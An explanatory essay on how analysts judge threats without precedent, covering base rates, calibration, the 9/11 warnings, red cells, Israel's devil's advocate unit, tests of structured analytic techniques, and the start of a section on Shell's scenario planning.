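# How experts judge the plausibility of threats that have never happened

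## What it means to judge a threat with no precedent

Threat assessment means estimating whether someone will try to cause harm, how they would do it and how much damage would follow. Assessors can count past cases of common crimes such as burglary, but some of the attacks that worry governments and companies most have never been carried out. Intelligence agencies, insurers and, more recently, companies that build AI systems still have to decide how much money and effort to devote to these threats.

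Judging a threat with no precedent depends on the judgement of people who know the subject. Booker's *Elicited Expert Knowledge* uses the failure of nuclear deterrence as its example. The record consists of two wartime uses of nuclear weapons and a handful of close calls. From that record, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz has argued that deterrence works, while Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, has argued that it is prone to fail. Booker writes that in cases like this, expert knowledge may be the only source of information.

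### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The reference class, which is the set of past cases an assessor groups with the new one, determines the base rate. Most of the difficulty comes from deciding which past events are of the same kind as the new one.

Before 11 September 2001, nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a building, so the base rate for that event was zero. If the event is described slightly more broadly, the base rate is no longer zero. Researchers have detailed records of 828 hijackings from before 1986 alone. Suicide attackers had already used truck bombs, and in 2000 they used a boat against the American warship USS Cole, which is why the 9/11 Commission, in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, thought the leap from trucks to planes "not far-fetched". *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large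 Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a still broader class, all terrorist attacks in the modern record, and compares them by death toll. By that measure 9/11 is an extreme member of a very large class, with nearly 3,000 dead, almost six times the toll of the next largest attack.

These descriptions are all true, but each gives a different starting number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main accounts, including the one that defines probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, an assessor cannot avoid the problem by asking an expert for a personal estimate instead of counting similar events, since the estimate will still depend on how the expert classifies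 the event. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, but cannot solve it for any one of them.

Forecasters who choose their own reference class can cheat, perhaps without noticing, by defining the class so that it assumes their conclusion. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from a forecasting course, cites an article whose author gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election after placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president".

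As a partial remedy, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested picking several reference classes and comparing their statistics. He credited the idea to the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg in a conversation reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). If the classes agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they disagree, the assessor needs to think more. For a suicide hijacking in 2001, they disagreed badly. Hijackers had often wanted hostages to bargain with, while suicide bombers wanted to kill people and expected to die. The conflict would not have produced a number, but it suggests it was worth finding out whether any group had members who were willing to die and able to fly a large jet.

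### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can trace a coherent causal path to it from the present without contradicting anything known. Probability here means a number, and an entirely plausible threat can have a one in ten thousand chance of happening this year.

People who write about the future often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) tried to correct this habit. Booker finds the same looseness in writing on deterrence, in phrases such as "possible but not probable", and recommends making experts define their terms or give examples. Some of the confusion seems to go beyond vocabulary. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed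 264 people diagrams of the forces acting on Covid-19 deaths in England and on UK house prices. They then asked some participants for "probable" high and low future values of each, others for "plausible" values and the rest for "surprising" ones.

The median house price at the time was £264,244. The average gap between participants' high and low values was £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising values, depending on how complex a diagram they saw, compared with £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £66,000 to £85,000 for probable ones. The difference between plausible and probable was small for house prices and not statistically significant for Covid deaths. The participants were graduates recruited online, with no special knowledge of either subject, so experts might do better. Still, an organiser who asks for "plausible" scenarios to stretch people's imagination may get roughly the same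 answers as one who asks for probable ones.

An assessor may have to answer any of the three questions, because they serve different decisions. Someone drawing up a first list of threats, or trying to close off a route altogether, needs to know whether an attack is possible. Emergency planners need plausible cases to prepare for, and whoever sets the budget needs probabilities to compare risks. The UK government's public National Risk Register uses all three ideas. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes every entry as a realistic possible event with national impact. Officials write up each one as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes, and then give it a percentage likelihood. The UKHSA, the country's health security agency, also uses scenarios of this kind and warns readers that they do not predict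 what is most likely to happen. The method is somewhat circular, because officials must judge probability to exclude the "highly unlikely" before they formally estimate it.

### Why an attack differs from an accident

A deliberate threat needs someone with the intent to cause harm, the capability to do it (skills, money, materials) and the opportunity, meaning a vulnerable target within reach. Britain's method follows this division closely. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), departments judge malicious risks by assessing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then combining the three into one percentage. For floods and industrial accidents, they estimate likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis.

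Officials judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because threats from people can change much faster. Both kinds appear on the same chart, which makes comparing them slightly misleading. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, while a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, but both appear in the same column.

More fundamentally, an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can find things out and respond to them. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Suppose the attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. However skilled the experts are, their ranking is then wrong because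 the attacker used it to choose.

Secrecy does not fully solve this, as a second example of theirs shows. An attacker can afford one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A would succeed with probability 30% and plan B with probability 60%, and either success would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis puts all the defences there. But suppose the attacker can run a test beforehand that reveals whether B will work. Sixty per cent of the time it will, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

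- guarding B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- guarding both lightly: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The margin is modest, and Brown and Cox chose the numbers to make a point. If the test could only move B's chances to 80% or 40%, and a similar test could only move A's to 35% or 25%, the attacker would pick B whatever the results, and guarding B alone would be correct.

Ezell and colleagues, whose article prompted this reply, had argued that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know, and that this is as true of attacks as of storms or machine failures. That seems right as a statement about probability, but in practice what an attacker does depends on what the attacker knows, and the defender's estimate may leave that out entirely.

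Real attackers do switch methods. Enders and Sandler, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackings, found that screening deterred new attempts in general, but the measures it examined did not reduce hijackings by terrorists. Screening that deters someone who wants free passage to Cuba may do little against a person with stronger motives. So a base rate from before a new defence is a doubtful guide to what happens after it, especially for the most determined attackers.

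### Checking an estimate against what happens

The usual standard for judging an estimate, such as an expert's 2% chance of some attack next year, is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The same idea applies to ranges. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) gives the example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where someone is overconfident if their "90% certain" ranges contain the true number less than 90% of the time. Booker reports that experts asked for such ranges tend to make them as much as two or three times too narrow.

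To score forecasts one at a time, researchers commonly use the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. For a forecast of 10%:

- no attack: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- attack: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better, and the forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

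A single quiet year, though, barely tests a low probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack that year at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and no attack comes. The first expert gets the better score, 0.0001 against 0.01, where lower is better. But both expected a quiet year, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, so an observer who began with equal trust in the two should now favour the first by only about 52 to 48. If the attack had happened, the observer should have favoured the second by ten to one. Experts also struggle with very small probabilities, and Booker notes how hard it is for anyone to tell one in a million from one in ten million.

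A decision-maker cannot wait for the outcome to show whether an expert is right, so they have to ask what gives the expert an advantage. Rae and Alexander, who write about industrial accidents, list private information, an understanding of the causes at work, and a general talent for extrapolating from the past. Only the understanding of causes is much help with a novel event, and all three are weakest where there is little history and the mechanism is poorly understood. In 2001, an aeronautical engineer could have said a good deal about what a fuel-laden airliner would do to a building, but very little about who might want to crash one into it.

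### The two errors

An assessor can dismiss a real threat or inflate an imaginary one. A defence that costs £50 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion is worth buying if the chance of an attack while the defence lasts is above 5%. The two experts above would give opposite advice on whether to buy it, and after a year without an attack their employer still could not tell whose advice had cost it money.

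The harm from dismissing a real threat is whatever the attack destroys. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans, so some officials could regard it as a nuisance that existing policy handled proportionately. The 9/11 Commission Report shows how long no one openly challenged that view.

Exaggerating a threat costs money, and the spending may achieve little. A research review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and some signs that certain measures increase the harm. Exaggeration also takes up attention, and enough exaggerated threats can lead someone to dismiss a real one. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House before the September 11 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been hard to spot among tens of thousands of others.

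The two errors also leave different evidence. A missed attack causes casualties and usually leads to an inquiry. When an agency inflates a threat, no attack follows, but that is also what happens when a defence succeeds, so officials who overspend rarely have to answer for it. This probably pushes agencies to inflate threats that are already prominent, but it doesn't help them notice threats that nobody has thought of.

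### The order of the work

Assessors start by listing threats, because any threat missing from the list gets no estimate. They then describe each one as a scenario, a sequence of events with an actor, a target and a method. The wording of the scenario determines what any later estimate refers to. Next, they estimate how likely each scenario is, using a base rate if there is a defensible reference class, and otherwise an estimate for each step of the attack or an expert's overall judgement. Experts usually give different estimates, so someone has to combine them.

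The result goes into a risk register, a list giving each risk a likelihood, an impact, an owner and countermeasures. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), guidance for businesses from the US standards agency NIST, follows much the same order, from written scenarios to recorded likelihoods and impacts. The owner then has to pay for a defence, watch for signs that somebody is preparing the attack, or accept the risk and say so. Paying for a defence means redoing the estimate, because the attacker's best option may have changed.

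## How threats are missed or dismissed, and the red cells meant to prevent it

In the chapter where it discussed imagination, the 9/11 Commission described several officials who had thought of the September 11 attacks, or something very like them, beforehand. They or their colleagues then dropped the idea, rated it unlikely or failed to interest anyone with the power to act. People still tend to remember the attacks as something nobody had thought of, partly because the Commission made "failure of imagination" a stock phrase in Washington.

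### What officials had already imagined

By 2001 American agencies had heard several times that someone might use an aircraft as a weapon. An accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, told the Philippine authorities in 1995 that the two men had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the agencies received a report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, and a month later a source described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either 1998 report.

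In 1998 Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism coordinator, tested the idea by chairing a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how they could respond. The Pentagon's officials said they could send up aircraft from Langley Air Force Base, but they would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and no mechanism existed for doing that. The participants left without a clear way to close this gap in the defences.

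Planners at NORAD, the military command that guards North American airspace, also imagined aircraft as weapons. One proposed scenario had a hijacked airliner from overseas crash into the Pentagon, but the planners dropped it early on because they thought it too unrealistic and because it distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. In the scenarios they did use, the aircraft came from abroad, which gave defenders time to identify and intercept them, but the hijackers of 2001 took over domestic flights from Boston, Newark and Washington. The Commission accepted that NORAD would have struggled to win support for a costly change of posture against a threat that had never occurred, but noted that its commanders did not search the available intelligence and try to make the case.

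"Failure of imagination" mostly meant that nobody did much with what people had imagined. The Commission wrote that the hard part was to "figure out a way to turn a scenario into constructive action". Some people also failed to think of the attack at all. In 1996 a presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government about aviation security, but it concentrated on bombs in aircraft and did not mention suicide hijackings. Even people who were alarmed about al-Qaeda underestimated the scale. A week before the attacks, Clarke asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to picture the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

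### Why the FAA rated a suicide hijacking unlikely

In early August 1999 the FAA's civil aviation security intelligence office summarised the threat of a hijacking by Osama bin Laden's organisation. The analysts listed a few main scenarios, one of which was a "suicide hijacking operation". They called it "an option of last resort" and judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" to negotiate the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, the imprisoned "Blind Sheikh", and other captives.

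The argument makes sense if the hijackers want prisoners released. They would then need living hostages and someone to negotiate with, and crashing the plane would kill the hostages. Its weakness is that it assumes this was al-Qaeda's aim. The assumption had some basis, since the president's daily intelligence briefing had reported in December 1998 that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free Rahman. But the analysts seem to have treated the aim of one reported plot as the aim of the whole organisation.

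The government already had contrary evidence. The National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995, a formal assessment for all the American intelligence agencies, had warned that the 1993 World Trade Center bombers meant to kill many people and had no more traditional political goal. The men who bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998 had not taken hostages either. But the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios, so the FAA's analysts had no competing analysis to respond to.

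Suppose the analysts had allowed a one in five chance that al-Qaeda hijackers would want to kill people rather than free prisoners, and had thought that hijackers who wanted to kill would crash the plane half the time. Suicide hijackings would then make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the al-Qaeda hijackings they expected, even if hijackers who wanted prisoners freed never crashed a plane. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the FAA could judge suicide hijacking a "last resort" only if it was nearly certain about the motive.

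### Four steps against surprise attack

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence officers spent decades developing methods to detect a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission found that nearly all these methods shared four steps, and then looked for each step in the work on al-Qaeda and aircraft. Much of that work should have fallen to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC).

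| Step | What was missing before September 2001 |
|---|---|
| Imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The CTC did not analyse, from the enemy's perspective, how an aircraft might serve as a weapon |
| Choose indicators, the observable signs that someone is preparing the most dangerous attacks | The CTC chose none for this method; one might have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators |
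| Collect intelligence on those indicators | The CTC did not propose any monitoring, and the managers of intelligence collection did not ask for it |
| Adopt defences, or at least arrange for an earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analysed the defences inside aircraft or against aircraft that terrorists controlled |

Each omission made the next one more likely. The Commission thought an analysis from the enemy's side would soon have shown that the attackers' main constraint was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a person before. A group without one has to recruit a pilot or train one, usually at a flight school, and investigators can ask flight schools about their students.

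In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of central intelligence received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the warning system because nobody had told the people running it that flying lessons mattered. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the methods for detecting and warning of surprise attacks "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

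It made one exception, for al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to which analysts had applied the methods. The CTC's head of analysis until 1999 had taken "catastrophic terrorism" to mean only attacks with such weapons, and had played down even those. Analysts apparently worked carefully on threats already considered catastrophic, but not on hijackings, which had long tended to end in negotiations.

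The verdict concerns what officials did with the methods, and doesn't establish that using them would have stopped the hijackers. Clarke conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once. But some of the defences the Commission listed as likely results of a serious examination, such as stronger cockpit doors and different instructions for air crew, would probably have made this attack much harder.

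### The reply from hindsight

The Commission began its chapter by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after an event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. Her warning applies to the Commission's own findings.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in the 1970s. He gave people an account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, and named a different one to each group. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told was true, and they considered the facts that pointed to it more relevant. The effect remained even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

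In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devoted a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to this bias, since it affects anyone who evaluates intelligence reports after the event.

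Flight training is an obvious indicator to anyone who knows about the hijackers. An analyst in 1999 might just as sensibly have chosen attempts to buy anti-aircraft missiles, because senior officials had been told in a June 1998 briefing that bin Laden was threatening American aircraft with them. With a dozen plausible methods of attack and several indicators for each, intelligence collectors would have had a long list to watch.

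Another difficulty was the volume of warnings, which Clarke thought had probably run to hundreds of thousands. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 reports, one of which is true. The analyst recognises a true report nine times out of ten and flags one false report in twenty. That produces about 500 false alarms, so the chance that any flagged report is the true one is about 1 in 550. Now suppose an indicator cuts the pile to 100 reports and the true one is still among them. The same analyst flags about five false reports, and the chance rises to about 15%. This is a strong argument for choosing indicators in advance, provided that the chosen indicator doesn't exclude the true report.

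Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, rejects the diagnosis. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), he blames the FBI for failing at both central coordination and local control, and adds that the attackers were sometimes lucky. The Commission's own evidence partly supports him. The FBI's acting director did not learn of Moussaoui's arrest until September 11, although the director of central intelligence had known for weeks.

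Together, these replies make it much harder to say that someone should have forecast the attack, but they do less to excuse the FAA's reasoning. An analyst could have compared the assumption about prisoners with the 1995 estimate at the time, without hindsight.

### How a red cell works

A red cell is a small group told to think as the adversary would, or to argue against the prevailing view. The name covers several quite different arrangements, but most have a senior sponsor, a question to answer, and a written product that its reader is supposed to use.

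George Tenet, the CIA's director, ordered the creation of the agency's red cell the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it started work on 13 September. He wanted it to tell him things others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. According to Clement, whose history of the period appears on the CIA's website, the members were mainly analysts from the agency's analytical directorate, and analysts from other agencies have since done tours there. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* quotes a description of them as people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". They began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects.

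They usually produce a written analysis that works through an unwelcome possibility. A teaching guide to *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations book by the political scientist Micah Zenko, lists two that are publicly available, both from early 2010. One is titled "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?" The other is about why it might be unwise to count on public apathy to keep West European countries in the Afghan war. Both consider what would follow if something policymakers took for granted stopped being true. Neither title mentions an estimate of how likely that is.

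The Department of Homeland Security brought in outsiders for its Analytic Red Cell. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination*, a June 2004 Washington Post article, reported that its members included futurists, philosophers, software programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. Typically about 20 people met for a day in leased offices near Washington. They split into smaller groups, and each group worked on a different question that began by asking them to suppose they were terrorists.

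The thriller writer Brad Meltzer, one of the recruits, explains in *Heroes For A Day* that the department already had hundreds of people who had read the same books and were thinking the same thoughts about the same targets. A Washington Post blog post about a departmental report on how terrorists might exploit a hurricane gave the department's stated purpose as to "complement" threat projections based on intelligence (reposted in Forno 2005).

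The US government had recruited novelists before. Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) recalls that the Navy employed Robert Heinlein and other science fiction writers at a Philadelphia laboratory. It also quotes the thriller writer Brad Thor, who called the department's programme the most forward-thinking he had ever seen the government run. Schneier called a similar exercise with science fiction writers "embarrassing". Both opinions are weak evidence, because Thor was a participant and Schneier wasn't in the room. A better test would be whether any session led an official to change a defence or look for a new kind of information, but the public accounts don't settle that.

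A red cell's effect depends at least as much on who receives its findings as on who its members are. From 1995 the FAA had its own red team of six or seven security experts, who repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. Zenko said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the team reported the weaknesses to the FAA, which did little to make the airlines fix them. The tests changed little, even though evidence from actual defences should be harder to dismiss than an imagined scenario.

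A red cell can also work more closely with the analysts who handle incoming reports. *Red Gaming in Support of the War on Terrorism* (Moore, Whitley and Craft, 2004) describes a three-day game held in July 2003 by Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The organisers wanted to know whether red teaming could help analysts decide what a piece of information might imply and what to look for next. These are the second and third steps in the Commission's list, and they give the exercise a more definite use than a day spent generating ideas.

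### Israel's devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever conclusion the organisation has reached. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century for an official who helped decide on candidates for sainthood. Israel's military intelligence directorate adopted the idea after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes a little-known attempt by American agencies to set up their own programme after the same war.

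The Israeli unit has been right about important threats. In 2006 a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had such weapons. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had disagreed, citing reports that Hezbollah had Iranian surface-to-sea missiles.

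The unit's head also warned of trouble before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about a letter he wrote that December. By this account, he wrote to all the senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same argument in person on 26 and 27 September, the second time to the head of military intelligence. The prevailing assessment was that Hamas wanted quiet.

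CTC Sentinel (2024), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reports that Israeli intelligence did receive warnings, contrary to early commentary. Researchers at IDA, an American defence research institute, quote a more specific warning, an email in which a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit told senior officers that the Hamas plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

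The devil's advocate's case reportedly concerned motive and timing, while the sergeant had evidence about the method. One memo containing both might have been more persuasive, though a confident organisation might have dismissed that too. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* cites a former head of the unit who says strategic warning has to rest on all the available sources rather than on selected raw reports.

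Pascovich notes in *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* that a devil's advocate's contrary assessment is sometimes artificial. Someone whose duty is to disagree will do so whether or not the prevailing view is wrong, so the disagreement itself is almost no evidence that the view is wrong. Only the reasons can be informative, and a busy commander has to read them closely to judge whether a memo is serious.

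### Tests of the methods

Intelligence agencies class devil's advocacy as one of many "structured analytic techniques", set procedures meant to counter common errors of judgement. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring American agencies to use such techniques. The agencies did so with very little evidence about whether the techniques worked.

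In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) searched three small sets of intelligence publications for signs of structured techniques. They found them in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council products and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The publications that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. The reviewers did not compare the two groups' accuracy. They also knew which papers had used a technique, and analysts who chose to use one may have differed from those who didn't.

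Artner and colleagues report academic findings that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already hold. Perhaps people who have listened to an official dissenter feel that they have considered the objections.

The best-tested technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop people from just collecting support for the theory they started with. If the FAA's analysts had used ACH, they would have needed at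 least a second column, for hijackers who wanted to kill people.

The scoring rule can favour an explanation with almost no support over one with strong support. Suppose four of five pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and the fifth strongly contradicts it, so that A's ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Explanation B's ratings on the same evidence are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the method favours B.

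Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of ACH training before the test and the other half to work without it. Everyone then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, so the right answer could be calculated. The most likely tribe, with a 46% probability, made up 30% of the population.

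| What analysts did | ACH training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
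| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals in the last column vary because the researchers could not judge every answer. The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. The neglect of population shares is a particular problem because these are the base rates. ACH has no step for using them. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation.

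The same analysts also gave each tribe a probability. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the group without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

Defenders of ACH could object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that didn't help with a tidy problem should do better with messier ones. That is reasonable, but participants received a complete list of four tribes, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That ability is important for judging threats without precedent.

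Later studies have also failed to show that ACH improves accuracy. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and those who used ACH did no better than those who used no technique. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested the layout of the ACH table. The standard layout did not reduce people's tendency to favour their initial theory, but swapping its rows and columns did.

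Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues offered an explanation in a 2018 critique of structured techniques in general. Many biases have an opposite, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, so a technique that corrects one can cause the other. The techniques also split a judgement into many smaller ones, each of which can introduce inconsistency. The British experiment fits this second criticism, since only 1 of the 25 trained analysts applied a rating scale consistently across the evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose ratings the researchers could check.

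Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are worth using even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that others can review and, he thinks, the discipline reduces the risk of a catastrophic misjudgement. The record is less useful when the analyst's conclusion doesn't follow from it, as was the case for 9 of the 25 trained analysts.

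### What to take from a red cell

None of these experiments tested a red cell, and the evidence on ACH applies to red cells only indirectly. Still, structured techniques seem to help with qualities such as breadth and thoroughness, which are close to what a red cell is for. A red cell can describe a scenario in enough detail for others to examine, identify the constraint an attacker would find hardest to overcome, and list the indicators that someone is trying to overcome it.

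The indicators need checking before anyone spends money on collecting them. In the British experiment, 18 of the trained analysts suggested 68 things to watch for. The researchers judged that 22 could confirm the analysts' conclusions, 19 could count against them and 27 could do either, depending on the circumstances. A useful indicator is one that would be rare if nobody were planning the attack. Many men take flying lessons, for example, but it is rare for men with known links to a terrorist group to take lessons on large jets.

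A red cell is a poor source of probabilities because its members start by assuming that the attack happens and ask how. Artner and colleagues describe an exercise in which several American agencies assumed that a damaging event had taken place and worked out its possible causes, timing, actors, targets and methods. By design, the participants did not estimate how likely the event was. People chosen for unusual ideas also have no particular record of accurate forecasting, and working through a vivid story may make it seem more likely to everyone involved.

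It therefore makes sense for people outside the red cell to estimate how likely its scenarios are. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want American agencies to connect structured techniques more closely with forecasting methods, and forecasters could work from a red cell's scenarios. An FAA official who read a good red cell memo in August 1999 would still not have known whether the chance of a suicide hijacking was 1% or 10%, but would have had a reason to ask what al-Qaeda wanted and who was learning to fly.

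## Scenario planning at Shell and what it does to judgement

Scenario planning means preparing for several different futures instead of forecasting one. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took it up in the early 1970s. The method owes much of its fame to the claim that Shell was ready for the crisis of October 1973, when OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing countries, cut output and the price of oil quadrupled. A red cell usually imagines one attack, whereas a Shell scenario described the whole market the company might face over the next decade or so. But like threat assessors, Shell's planners had to get busy people to prepare for something that had never happened on that scale.

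### The method step by step

Pierre Wack, a French economist, led this work at Shell from 1971 to 1981 and explained it in two articles for the Harvard Business Review. In the first, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail at turning points, when a company most needs to change its plans. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was for American output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

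Wack's planners began by separating what was already determined from what was uncertain. He called an event predetermined if it had happened, or almost certainly would, but its consequences had not yet arrived. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week.

Shell's planners found many of their predetermined elements by studying each oil-producing country's interests. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, because the country would by then be pumping more oil than the industry found there. Iran would then want higher prices more than higher production. Wack commented, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Meanwhile, demand was rising fast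 in the United States, Europe and Japan. By 1973 the planners had concluded that a sharp price rise was coming, and that only its timing, its size and the reactions to it were uncertain.

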